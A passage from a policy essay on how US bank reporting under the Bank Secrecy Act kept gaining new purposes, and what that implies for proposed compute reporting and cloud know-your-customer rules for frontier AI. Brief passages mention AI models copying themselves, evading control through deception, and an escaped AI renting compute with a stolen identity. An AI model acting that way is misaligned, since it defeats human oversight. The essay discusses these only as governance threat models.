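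The IRS values currency reports mainly as evidence in cases it already has. The median report it used was for a little over $12,000. If the $10,000 threshold had kept up with inflation since 1972, banks would not have had to file most of the reports it used.

### Drug cartels as terrorists

The 2001 changes extended a system shaped by the war on drugs to terrorism. In 2025, the government applied the terrorism label to drug traffickers. After President Trump signed Executive Order 14157 on January 20, the State Department listed various Latin American cartels as foreign terrorist organizations.

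Listing cartels as terrorist groups gave police and prosecutors little new access to bank reports, because they could already use them in drug cases. It matters more for intelligence agencies. The purpose clause lets them use the reports to protect against terrorism and does not mention drugs, but on a natural reading it now covers the finances of any listed cartel.

The listing also gives banks a reason to report a lawful business that seems to be paying a cartel, not just cartel cash coming in. Knowingly giving material support to a listed terrorist organization is a crime even if the money was legally earned.

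In July 2025 FinCEN began a series of meetings with banks and police to support the order, first in the Texas border cities of McAllen and El Paso. Other measures against the cartels did not depend on the terrorism label. In June 2025, for example, FinCEN used special measures under a fentanyl law against two Mexican banks and a brokerage.

FinCEN also lowered the reporting threshold along part of the border. Check cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses there must file currency transaction reports on cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. By September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN had dropped the counties in California and Arizona and narrowed the coverage in Texas and New Mexico to particular zip codes. The renewed order runs until March 1, 2027. The reports go into the same database whether the customer is a cartel's courier or a construction worker paying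 $1,200 in cash to send money to his family.

### Fraud in public programs

FinCEN has also used bank reports to protect government spending. In July 2026 it alerted banks to theft of federal student aid, and in August it renewed an order covering Minnesota, where fraudsters had diverted state and federal benefits and laundered some of the money overseas. In September it published an analysis of reports describing about $17.5 billion in suspected health care fraud.

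An earlier alert, on fraudulent claims for a pandemic tax credit, led to about 1,250 suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN. That was almost four times the number filed under its alert on Hamas. Benefit fraud is a crime, so even the 1970 clause covered this use.

### What Executive Order 14406 asked for

Immigration is the newest major use. FinCEN had warned banks about human smuggling as early as 2014, and in November 2025 it issued an alert on cross-border transfers by people in the country illegally. On May 19, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14406, which the Federal Register's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026) prints in full. He gave the Treasury 60 days to warn financial institutions about "non-work authorized populations and their employers", with red flags for six kinds of activity:

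- payroll tax evasion by employers or labor brokers;
- foreign identity documents, shell companies and accounts in other people's names that hide who owns the money;
- off-the-books wages paid through unregistered money businesses or payment apps;
- repeated small cash deposits or withdrawals that match payroll dates;
- signs of forced labor;
- the use of an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN) to get credit or open an account by someone without verified lawful status.

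Most of these involve a crime or an attempt to hide one, but having an ITIN is legal. The IRS issues these numbers to foreigners who need to file American taxes but cannot get a Social Security number. An ITIN does not show whether its holder may live or work in the country.

### The June advisory

FinCEN and three bank regulators issued the warning on June 5. Much of FinCEN (2026) describes an ordinary tax fraud. A builder writes a $10,000 check to a shell company for framing work that the company never does. The labor broker behind the company cashes the check, keeps 4 to 10 percent, and uses the rest to pay the builder's workers in cash or through a payment app. Nobody withholds payroll taxes, and the broker may also cheat the insurer that covers workplace injuries. Two Honduran citizens who ran such a scheme from 2015 to 2022 cashed about $89 million in checks and cost the government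 more than $38 million. One received a 17-year sentence.

The advisory also lists 18 red flags, some of which could describe a worker who hasn't defrauded anyone. Suppose the restaurant owner hires a cook who has no permission to work. The cook opens a bank account with an ITIN and uses it only to send money to his mother in Guatemala. This matches a red flag for workers in hospitality and a few other industries whose accounts show little except remittances abroad.

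The bank would not have to report him for that alone. FinCEN told banks that no single red flag proves anything and that the list does not change their legal duties. The $5,000 minimum for suspicious activity reports still applies. If the bank files a report, FinCEN wants it to include the key term "FINANCIALINTEGRITY-2026-A002".

The same advisory encourages banks and the public to send tips about employers to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE's investigators can also search bank reports themselves, and did so about 290,000 times in fiscal year 2024, before the current policy began. The advisory links its red flags to fraud, which fits the purpose clause's "criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations". It is less clear whether an ordinary deportation case would fit.

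### Reports on human smuggling

On August 13, 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of 67,540 reports that banks and other firms had filed from 2023 to 2025 about suspected human smuggling, meaning the transport of people into or within the country without authorization. FinCEN found the reports by searching for a key term from a January 2023 alert. The reports described $4.9 billion in suspicious activity, but they made up about one in 200 suspicious activity reports filed in those years.

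According to Mondaq, money transmitters and similar businesses filed about 97 percent of the reports but accounted for only $519 million, or about $8,000 a report. Banks and other deposit-takers filed 3 percent and accounted for about $3 billion, or roughly $1.5 million a report.

The money transmitters' most common reason for suspicion, given in 57 percent of their reports, was that they could not verify a family connection between sender and recipient. In 13 percent, the money had moved along known migration routes. Payments to smugglers may well fit these patterns, but so do payments to friends, landlords and lenders. The totals measure what firms suspected, and the summary does not include how many reports led to a smuggler.

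### The proposed rule on company owners

A customer due diligence rule from 2016 requires banks to identify the people behind a company that opens an account. These are everyone who owns at least 25 percent of it and one person who runs it. The executive order gave the Treasury 90 days to propose a stricter version, and FinCEN issued the proposal on November 17, three months late. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) identifies three main changes:

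- Banks would no longer have to repeat the ownership check each time an existing company opened another account. FinCEN had already allowed this in February.
- Banks could not accept an ITIN as an owner's identifying number.
- The rule would state that banks may ask about owners' immigration status and permission to work.

Under the proposal, the cook could still open a personal account with his ITIN, because the rule on individual customers would not change. But if he started a catering company, he would need another document, such as a foreign passport, to open its account. FinCEN suggested that a foreign identity document from an owner who lives in the United States might itself justify further questions, according to Biometric Update's *Treasury proposes immigration status checks in financial identity verification*.

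FinCEN's proposal would not generally require banks to collect customers' immigration status, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). The administration had reportedly considered making firms verify every customer's citizenship, but the president left this out of the May order, according to Cooley's *White House Issues Executive Orders Targeting Financial System Integrity, Fintech Innovation*. The measures stood as follows at the end of November 2026.

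| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Advisory with red flags | Ordered in May, issued June 5; creates no new legal duty |
| Guidance on the risks of lending to people without work authorization | Ordered in May, issued July 13 |
| Ban on ITINs for company owners, and permission to ask about their status | Proposed November 17; comments due January 19, 2027 |
| Stricter identity checks on individual customers, including limits on foreign consular cards | The order told regulators only to consider them, by mid-November |
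| Citizenship checks on every customer | Reportedly considered, then left out of the order |

### Fraud control or immigration control

Supporters describe these measures as fraud control. Employers who pay workers off the books avoid taxes and can undercut honest competitors. Some workers use stolen Social Security numbers, which can leave the victims with higher tax bills. The order also cites the risk that deported borrowers will stop repaying their loans.

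Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the June advisory "does not ask banks to become immigration officers", according to Dallas Sun's *US widens bank reporting rules tied to immigration efforts*. Travis Hill, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, welcomed the November proposal because it would let banks focus on the greatest threats (FDIC (2026)).

Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute told the newspaper that the administration was "trying to get as close to the line as possible". Banks said they had not traditionally collected citizenship information and would need new procedures and paperwork to do so. Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Advisory Raises Screening, Fair Banking Concerns* reported a fear that the May order would push banks toward becoming "immigration-adjacent screeners".

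The law firms saw legal risks for banks in the November proposal. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) noted that FinCEN did not define the risk indicators that would justify asking about immigration status or address anti-discrimination law, so a bank that asked could face claims from customers. WilmerHale warned that Congress, state authorities or a later administration might investigate why a bank had collected the information and whether it had helped immigration enforcement.

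Payroll fraud in construction is real, but banks were already reporting it before the 2026 measures. FinCEN sent them a notice about it in August 2023, and in 2025 they reported more than $2.5 billion in suspicious activity of this kind. The case for the measures therefore depends on how much a customer's immigration status helps banks detect the fraud beyond the older warning signs. An ITIN adds little because it has so many lawful uses.

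The measures could also leave investigators with less information. Immigrants' advocates told the Dallas Sun that the scrutiny might drive people out of banks and into cash. Banks are less able to report on a worker who has no account, and an employer can more easily pay him off the books. It is too soon after the advisory to know whether this is happening on a large scale.

### Reports the Treasury gave up

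The same administration also cut back some reporting. The 2020 Act had required companies to tell FinCEN who owned them, to keep criminals from hiding behind shell companies. A final rule that took effect on August 14, 2026 permanently exempted companies formed in the United States. Some foreign companies that register to do business in an American state must still report, but only their foreign owners.

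Ten weeks earlier, FinCEN had described shell companies in an advisory as the usual means of committing payroll fraud. Banks must still identify the owners of companies that open accounts, but they keep this information in their own files. The 2020 Act had called for a central database at FinCEN.

In November the Treasury also dropped a 2020 plan to collect information on smaller cross-border payments, including some in cryptocurrency. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* called the plan controversial. It would have lowered the threshold from $3,000 to $250, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Eyes Ban on Transactions with Shady Mexican Casinos*. Six months before the Treasury dropped it, the president had warned in Executive Order 14406 that terrorists and drug traffickers used "low-dollar cross-border funds transfers".

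## Why were new purposes so easy to add?

Between 1970 and 2026 the government found many new uses for bank reports and rarely gave one up. Six features of the system could explain why:

- the law's purpose clause asks little more than whether the reports are useful;
- a new agency can get access to the database without a new law;
- banks, not the government, pay to collect the information;
- customers often don't know what their bank has reported;
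- heavy penalties for missing a report encourage banks to file too many;
- draft laws were ready when a crisis came.

All six features describe bank reporting fairly well, but that doesn't show that any of them caused the expansion. A better test of each is to look for new purposes that appeared without it and proposals that failed despite it.

### Function creep and ordinary legislation

Scholars of surveillance call the gradual spread of a system beyond its original purpose "function creep". Bert-Jaap Koops of Tilburg University found that hundreds of publications a year used the term, usually as a criticism, but that nobody had analyzed it. His paper *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Each step looks like more of the same, but the system starts doing something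 different in kind. In his account, function creep differs from innovation because people don't sufficiently acknowledge that the change needs discussion. An ordinary amendment can change a system just as much, but legislators state what they are changing and opponents can answer them.

By this test, the shift to drug money in the 1980s was function creep, because prosecutors could make it under the existing clause without arguing for it. Section 358 in 2001 was closer to ordinary legislation, since Congress wrote intelligence work into the clause. The export control alerts of 2022 and 2023 fall somewhere between. FinCEN published them, but as guidance on a duty banks already had, so Congress never had to decide whether banks should help enforce export controls.

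Congress can vote for a change without discussing it. For example, the authority for suspicious activity reports came in a section of the Housing and Community Development Act of 1992. Markus Naarttijärvi writes in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) that the Swedish government defended each extension of preventive surveillance by citing the previous one as proof that nothing exceptional was happening. He calls this function creep, although each extension was made by law.

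In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz objects to treating function creep as an exception. He argues that designers build data systems to be repurposed, and that whoever has power over a system decides what counts as its proper purpose. The Bank Secrecy Act partly supports his argument. Its sponsors talked mostly about secret foreign accounts, but the clause they enacted covered any criminal, tax or regulatory investigation. Someone who takes the law's purpose from its text will find much less creep than someone who takes it from the sponsors' speeches.

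### What the law allowed

The explanation with the most evidence is the broad purpose clause, which let drug prosecutors, benefit fraud investigators and export control officials all use the reports without an amendment.

Some members of Congress objected to the Act's reach before it passed. According to a 1983 Justice Department report quoted by the Cato Institute, many of them thought the domestic reports were irrelevant to foreign bank secrecy, the problem the bill was supposed to solve. They wanted to remove the domestic reports from the bill and consider them later. Several also said the bill gave the Treasury secretary too much power. Wright Patman replied that the need was urgent, and the domestic reports stayed in.

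Intelligence agencies were an exception, because the clause did limit them to some extent. Its 1970 wording did not cover their work, so Congress had to amend it, and for nineteen years the new wording limited them to international terrorism. A clause that names a subject therefore restrains officials more than one that requires only usefulness. But its effect depends on who defines the subject, as the 2025 listing of drug cartels as terrorist organizations showed.

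### Why a second use costs less than the first

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh describes how an existing store of information makes further uses of it more likely, even if nobody changes their mind about those uses. He imagines a vote on putting police cameras on street lamps. Twenty percent of voters oppose the cameras on principle. Another 20 percent want them only if the police erase the tapes quickly and don't use face recognition. The other 60 percent want face recognition and permanent archives too. But 30 percent of each of the last two groups think any cameras would cost too much.

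If someone proposed the full system at once, it would get 42 percent and fail. The modest system gets those voters plus 14 percent from the middle group, and passes with 56 percent. Once the cameras are up, the objection to their cost disappears, and the proposal to add face recognition gets 60 percent. By voting for the modest system, the middle group has helped bring about the full system it wanted to avoid.

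Section 358 resembles the second vote. If banks had not already been reporting large cash transactions in 2001, Congress would have had to create a system covering tens of millions of transactions before intelligence agencies could search the reports for terrorists. Instead, it only had to let more people read reports that the government already held. Volokh advises anyone considering a new government power to ask what information, tools, experience and legal authority it would provide, and what these would make easier later.

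A central database makes it especially easy to give more agencies access. FinCEN opened its database to local police in 1993, and most states joined within about a year. The 1994 act then let the Treasury choose a single agency to pass suspicious activity reports to any appropriate law enforcement or supervisory agency. But drug prosecutors were using the Bank Secrecy Act by 1983, seven years before FinCEN existed, so the first big expansion didn't need a central database. Even with a database, the law can limit who uses it and for what. The CIA had to wait for Congress to give it access in 2001, and the European Union has confined the Treasury's searches of SWIFT messages to terrorism.

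### Costs, secrecy and penalties

Because banks pay to prepare the reports, officials don't have to ask Congress for the money. This helps explain how the system grew, but it also gives banks a reason to resist. Regulators proposed the "Know Your Customer" rule in December 1998, and one of them, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, received 254,394 comments over the next four months. An overwhelming majority strongly opposed the rule, and Murphy (2002), in *Money Laundering*, reports that opponents cited increased costs as well as privacy. The regulators withdrew it in March 1999. Letting another agency read existing reports doesn't add to banks' reporting work, so they have little commercial reason to fight it. This probably matters more than who paid for the reports originally.

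Bank customers might have a reason to object to a new use, but many never learn of it. Norbert Michel of the Cato Institute, a critic of the whole reporting system, told a House committee that federal investigators had asked banks to search customers' transactions for terms such as "MAGA" and "Trump" after the January 6, 2021 riot at the Capitol. He also cited evidence that Bank of America had given the FBI, without legal process, a list of people who used its cards in the Washington area around that day. These searches covered banks' own records, not the reports they file, but customers can't object to either use if they don't know about it.

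But secrecy can't be the whole explanation. A bank may tell a customer about a currency transaction report, and the rule behind it has been public since 1972, yet these reports spread to the same agencies as the confidential ones. Under *Miller*, even a customer who knows about a report has little chance of stopping the government in court. The depositors of 1998, by contrast, could comment before the rule took effect, when regulators could still withdraw it.

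Penalties made banks file more, as the jump in currency transaction reports after the Bank of Boston case showed. In 1992 Congress went further and let regulators revoke the federal charter of a bank guilty of money laundering and remove its officers or directors for various reporting violations, including some that other employees committed. Title III protected banks and their staff from lawsuits for reporting suspected crimes. A bank therefore risks much more by failing to report than by reporting too much.

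Penalties explain the size of the database better than they explain its added purposes. Drug prosecutors were already using the Act when officials barely enforced it, and Section 358 would have worked whatever the size of the fines. However, more reports do give other agencies more reason to want access.

### Crises and drafts

The attacks of September 2001 gave supporters of older bills the votes they had lacked. Murphy lists several bills from earlier that year whose contents ended up in Title III in some form. One, introduced by Senator Tom Daschle, covered American courts' authority over foreigners who launder money partly in the United States and extended the criminal law to laundering through foreign banks. Sections 317 and 318 of Title III deal with the same subjects.

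Section 358, which made the most important change of purpose, fits this explanation badly because it apparently had no earlier bill behind it. The alerts on export controls also followed a crisis, the invasion of Ukraine, but they needed no bill. Having a draft ready affects how much Congress can pass in a hurry, but it doesn't matter when officials can act alone.

A crisis doesn't always lead to expansion either. Sweden's Terrorist Act of the early 1970s allowed wiretaps, without the usual suspicion of a crime, on foreigners whom the state considered members of terrorist organizations but could not deport. It usually applied to no more than three people a year. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the powers to Swedish citizens but refused, writing that further exceptions were "out of the question". Swedish lawmakers widened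 preventive surveillance in 2007, after the attacks in the United States, Madrid and London. By then the government could cite the 1970s act as a precedent, although the act's drafters had justified it as an exception for a handful of people.

Baldwin and Koslosky's *Financial Institutions, Government, and 'Mission Creep'* explains why anti-terrorism laws tend to survive after the crisis. Supporters cite further attacks as evidence that the law is needed, and the absence of attacks as evidence that it is working. The shortage of figures on the results of bank reports makes this argument hard to refute, and it also means that a test of usefulness doesn't constrain much.

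### The defense of reuse

Congress approved most of the big expansions. It made money laundering a crime in 1986, authorized suspicious activity reports in 1992, gave intelligence agencies access to the reports in 2001, and used the 2020 Act to rewrite the law's purpose clause. In 2001 the Senate's anti-terrorism bill and the House's money laundering bill passed almost unanimously. Elected representatives are entitled to decide that a law passed against tax evasion should also help catch drug traffickers. If a majority later wants something that the first supporters did not, as in Volokh's example, it has a good claim to get it.

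The new targets were also serious, as the HSBC case and the September 11 attacks showed. It would be strange to stop officials from using evidence they already held of a murder plot because a bank had collected it for tax purposes.

Separate systems also have drawbacks, for privacy as well as budgets. Each would hold its own copy of many of the same personal details, and banks would file the same facts several times. Investigators dealt with some of this duplication before 1996, when they had to match up banks' criminal referral forms. A single database is easier to search and probably easier to audit.

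Fear of later uses can also do harm by defeating a modest measure that most people favor, if some of them vote against it because they expect others to extend it. Volokh takes such fears seriously but admits that slippery slope arguments have limited use. For example, any police force could in theory become the instrument of a police state, but countries have police anyway.

The defense is strongest where legislators openly considered the new use, and weaker for steps that officials took alone, such as the 2023 extension of export control reporting from Russia to the whole world. Inflation also expanded the cash reports without anyone deciding on it. The article *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that privacy law makes such gradual expansion easier by ignoring small encroachments until people get used to being watched. The 1998 protest is some evidence against this, since it came after nearly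 three decades of bank reporting. Koops's remedy, as Kornweitz summarizes it, is to assess a system regularly and openly justify any change in its use. That would have allowed nearly every expansion that Congress voted for, but officials would have had to justify the others.

### One case, chosen because it expanded

People cite bank reporting as a warning because it spread so far. Nobody would cite a reporting system that kept to its first purpose for fifty years. We can therefore learn from this history how expansion happens, but not how often. Volokh's examples have the same weakness. He notes that England, New York City and Australia registered guns before confiscating some, and concedes that nobody can be sure the registers contributed to the confiscations. He doesn't list registers that never led to confiscation.

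Estimating how often reporting systems gain new purposes would require choosing a set of systems without knowing what became of them, then counting how many gained one. But the history of bank reporting includes some failed attempts to add purposes, and comparing them with the successes is better than looking at the successes alone.

| Proposal | What it needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Drug prosecutors use cash reports, by 1983 | Existing reports | Went ahead under the 1970 clause |
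| State and local police get access, 1993 | Existing reports | FinCEN arranged it |
| Suspicious activity reports, 1996 | A new report | Adopted |
| "Know Your Customer" rule, 1998 | New information from customers | Withdrawn, but identity checks returned in 2001 |
| Intelligence agencies get access, 2001 | Existing reports | Congress approved it |
| Smaller cross-border payments, 2020 | New information from banks | Dropped in 2026 |
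| Companies report their owners, 2020 Act | A new report | Approved, then cut back to some foreign companies |
| Citizenship checks on all bank customers, 2026 | New information from customers | Reportedly considered, then left out |

All three proposals to reuse existing reports succeeded. Proposals that needed new information had mixed results, and every one that failed would have affected very large numbers of people or companies. These cases are not a random sample. They leave out car dealers, securities brokers and others, to whom Congress and the Treasury extended reporting without much trouble. And if FinCEN ever turned down an agency's request for access, the refusal probably left no public record, so reuse may fail more often than these cases suggest.

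Studying only one system also makes it hard to separate causes. The law has always included the usefulness test, and banks have always paid for the reports, so it is impossible to know what would have happened without either. Other kinds of records, with different rules, are a better guide.

### Conditions to check for compute reporting

With those reservations, five conditions are worth checking in any law on compute reporting. The first four make expansion easier even without a crisis, and the fifth matters only when the law blocks a new use.

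1. The law allows officials to use the reports wherever they would be useful, or for something as broad as "national security", instead of naming a specific danger such as rogue AI. A law that names the danger still meets this condition if officials can redefine it on their own.
2. One government office holds the reports in searchable form and can give other agencies access without a new law or a court order.
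3. A new use requires no extra work from the AI developers, chip sellers or data centers that file the reports, so they have little reason to resist it.
4. Nobody outside the government, such as a reporting company, its customers or a foreign state that supplies data, can block a new use before it begins.
5. If the law forbids the new use, a crisis makes legislators willing to change it quickly. Supporters can add more to the new law if they already have drafts.

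## What compute reporting has been proposed or required because of dangerous AI?

The United States nearly adopted a system of compute reporting in 2023 and 2024. President Biden ordered AI developers to report their largest training runs, and the Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey and proposed two sets of regulations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before either proposal became final. As of December 2026, the European Union and California require some reports from developers whose models took a great deal of compute to train, while the U.S. federal government relies on voluntary cooperation.

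### Why governments count compute

Developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialized chips that work together for weeks or months. A handful of companies design and make nearly all of these chips, and few developers can afford enough of them. Officials can't easily tell from outside whether an unfinished model will be dangerous, but they can find out how many chips a developer used and for how long, because the developer and the data center's owner both keep track. More compute usually produces a more capable model, so it serves as a warning sign, as $10,000 in cash does for banks. The sign is rough because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

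The American rules drew the line at 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers used in 2023 and 2024. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Real training runs achieve only part of this, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent utilization, the sum is:

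- 90 days contain 7.776 million seconds;
- one chip performs 989 trillion × 0.40 × 7.776 million ≈ 3.08 × 10^21 operations in that time;
- 10^26 ÷ (3.08 × 10^21) ≈ 32,500 chips.

At 30 percent utilization the developer would need about 43,300 chips, and at 50 percent about 26,000. If each chip cost $30,000, the 32,500 chips would cost almost $1 billion. Few companies could afford that. In September 2024, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its proposed reporting thresholds (Federal Register, 2024).

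The small number of companies over the threshold would grow if the threshold stayed the same. Newer chips do more than twice as much work as an H100, so fewer than 15,000 of them could reach 10^26 operations in the same 90 days. BIS expected more companies to exceed the threshold and wrote that updating it might limit the increase. The Treasury never updated its cash threshold in this way.

### Customer checks to catch hackers

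The first American order on this subject was a response to foreign hacking, not AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), on January 19, 2021. Foreign hackers were renting computers over the internet from American cloud providers. By the time investigators obtained records through legal process, the hackers had often moved to other machines and destroyed the evidence. Some rented through foreign resellers, which made them even harder to find.

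The order told the Commerce Department to propose know-your-customer checks for cloud providers. Providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and record their names, addresses, national identification numbers, means of payment, email addresses and telephone numbers. They would also log the IP addresses customers used to access their accounts and the time of each access. The providers would keep these records themselves rather than send them to the government.

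Trump also borrowed from Section 311, which lets the Treasury cut foreign banks off from American ones. The order let the Secretary of Commerce impose "special measures" that barred or restricted cloud accounts for a foreign person, or for foreign people in a country where many hackers obtained American cloud services. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary had to consider its effect on foreign policy and whether it would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. Section 311 requires the Treasury to consider similar factors.

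Cloud providers would have to limit other parties' access to the customer records. But under the order's closing provisions, nothing in it restricted "authorized intelligence, military, law enforcement, or other activities" that served national security or public safety, so officials were not limited to using the records to find hackers.

The Commerce Department had 180 days to propose regulations, but in September 2021 it only invited comments on how to write them, and it received 21. Some commenters doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers. Many urged the department to go further and help law enforcement get data from the companies that register internet domain names. These first calls to widen the rule came more than two years before the department proposed it.

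### From hackers to AI training

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Its safety section provided for two kinds of reports under two different laws (Federal Register, 2023).

Developers would report under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that helps the government make sure industry can supply the national defense. The order applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. They had to tell the government about:

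- their training plans, and how they protected the training from attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs in order to run it;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm.

Until the Commerce Department defined which models were covered, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where each cluster was and how much compute it had.

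The order set the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second, about 101,000 H100s at the 16-bit rate used above. A developer could cross the training threshold in 90 days with a third of the chips that would make its cluster reportable. The order did not specify whether to count 16-bit or 8-bit operations. The chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, so counting those would halve the number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold, to about 50,500.

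The second kind of report would come from cloud providers whose foreign customers trained large models. Biden based this duty on the national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015, which was also the basis of Trump's 2021 order. The reports were supposed to cover models that could help with cyberattacks. But until the Commerce Department wrote a test for that ability, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size described above. A Japanese company's weather model could have been covered. This was a form of purpose expansion within the compute rules, because an emergency declared over hacking became the legal basis for monitoring foreigners' AI training.

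Rogue AI was one of several dangers that the order's compute reporting was meant to address. Developers had to report tests of whether a model could copy itself, and the order's definition of a dual-use model included models that could evade human control through deception. The same provisions covered biological weapons, software attacks and attempts to influence events.

### What the two proposals would have collected

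BIS wrote the detailed regulations in 2024. It published the one on cloud providers in January and the one on developers in September.

| | Cloud providers (January 2024) | Developers (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who would report | American providers that knew a foreign customer was training a large model | Americans and American companies that trained a model above 10^26 operations, acquired a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to within six months |
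| When | Within 15 days | Every quarter, then within 30 days of receiving BIS's questions |
| Facts about people | Customer's name, address and owners; card or account number; email, telephone and internet addresses | Who owned and held the model's weights |
| Facts about the model | Estimated operations, dates, type of chip, protection of the weights | Training plans, protection of the weights, results of red-team tests |
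| Recipient | Commerce Department | BIS, part of the Commerce Department |
| Legal basis | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Defense Production Act |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that cloud providers carry out both the identity checks Trump had ordered and the new reporting Biden had ordered. Suppose a company in Singapore rents a cluster of 110,000 H100s from an American provider to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, which would meet both parts of the temporary test in Biden's order. When the company opened its account, the provider would verify its identity and that of anyone who owned at least 25 percent of it or exercised substantial control. Banks use the same percentage when a company opens an account. The provider would have 15 days to file a report after learning what the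 company was training. The bureau could then send further questions about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", which covers much more than hacking.

Providers would have to collect basic details from all customers, including Americans, because they could not otherwise tell who was foreign. They would have to verify only the foreign customers. BIS dropped national identification numbers from the required details after commenters objected that checking them would be a burden. It also proposed that providers tell customers that their identifying information might be disclosed, whereas banks do not tell customers about suspicious activity reports filed on them.

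Like banks, providers would have had strong reasons to report when in doubt. BIS took its definition of "knowledge" from the export control regulations, under which a firm that ignores strong signs of something can be treated as knowing it. A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

BIS expected law enforcement to use the customer records, so it proposed that providers keep them for two years after a customer closed or last used an account. Providers could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, and voluntarily helping law enforcement investigate cyberattacks would count in their favor. Providers would have to restrict access to the records by outsiders and by employees who didn't need them, but could still share information about threats with the government.

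BIS put the proposal for developers in a different set of regulations, which covers surveys of American industry. It does these surveys for other agencies, including the Defense Department, to find out whether manufacturers can meet the country's needs. BIS therefore explained the new reports partly as a way to learn whether the defense industry would have the AI models it needed. Safety testing was relevant too, because the military can't rely on a model that behaves unpredictably.

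Under the Defense Production Act, officials may not publish or disclose confidential information from these surveys unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. BIS called the information extremely sensitive and asked the public how to store it. The provision protects companies' secrets from their competitors, but unlike the limits that the European Union obtained on the use of SWIFT messages, it does not restrict officials' searches to a particular danger.

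One round of reporting took place, starting on January 26, 2024, when BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use models. Under the quarterly system, companies would have reported only changes to their answers. BIS estimated that quarterly reporting would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, an average of about 330 hours each if 15 had to report.

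This system would have been far smaller than bank reporting. Fifteen companies reporting quarterly would file 60 notices a year, while FinCEN received nearly 29 million reports in 2025. The small number is some protection against expansion, because each company would know what it had reported and could hire lawyers and lobbyists to contest a new use. Cloud providers' customers would be less able to do so, especially foreign ones.

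### Know-your-customer checks for chips

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security deliberately drew the comparison with banks. Its *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) cited the know-your-customer checks that other industries already carried out to address risks including fraud, theft and terrorism.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim developed the comparison with banking in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in October 2023. They proposed that the government require cloud providers to check who their largest customers were, keep records, and report high-risk customers. The rules would apply only above a compute threshold, which officials would revise as technology changed, so ordinary customers would not be affected. Egan and Heim argued that controlling access to rented chips was more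 precise than controlling chip sales, because a cloud provider can limit how much compute a customer uses or cut off access at any time, whereas a seller can't take back a chip it has shipped.

They also expected the checks to close loopholes in export controls, since a foreign company that cannot buy restricted chips may be able to rent them. Export control was therefore one of the scheme's original purposes, alongside early warning of dangerous advances in AI, so using the reports for it would not have expanded the scheme's purpose.

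In March 2024 Heim, Egan and six colleagues published a fuller design, *Governing Through the Cloud*. They proposed four jobs for cloud providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers were doing, and enforcing rules against those who broke them. They saw balancing confidentiality against reducing risk as a central difficulty. A provider can't freely inspect a customer's code or training data, which may be secret. But providers already have other information, such as how many chips a customer is using and how heavily. Heim and his colleagues argued that this was often enough to tell whether a customer was training a large model and how much compute it had used.

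Their method reduces what a provider must see, and so what it could leak or pass on. It does less to prevent reuse inside the government. Even a report containing only a customer's name, the dates and the number of operations would interest a trade negotiator or a criminal investigator. Banks' currency reports also contain little beyond names, dates and amounts, and police, tax officials and intelligence agencies all found uses for them.

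It is also unclear how well such checks would work against rogue AI. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would need computers to run on, and a provider that verified its customers might refuse to rent it any. But BIS proposed to verify only foreigners, so a system using a stolen American identity might pass. Copies of a model can also run on far fewer chips than the developer used to train it, so a report triggered at 10^26 operations would probably miss them. That threshold is better suited to finding people who are building a dangerous model.

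### What replaced the federal reports

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the basis for quarterly reports from developers and for reports on foreign training runs, both of which were aimed at dangerous AI. Trump's 2021 order, which was aimed at hackers, remained in place, so the Commerce Department could still pursue identity checks on foreign cloud customers.

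In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, describes the order as letting developers volunteer to work with the government on the security implications of their most capable models. An earlier outline would have given officials 90 days to examine these models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), but the final order gave them less time. The final order expressly rules out licensing or any requirement to clear a model with the government first.

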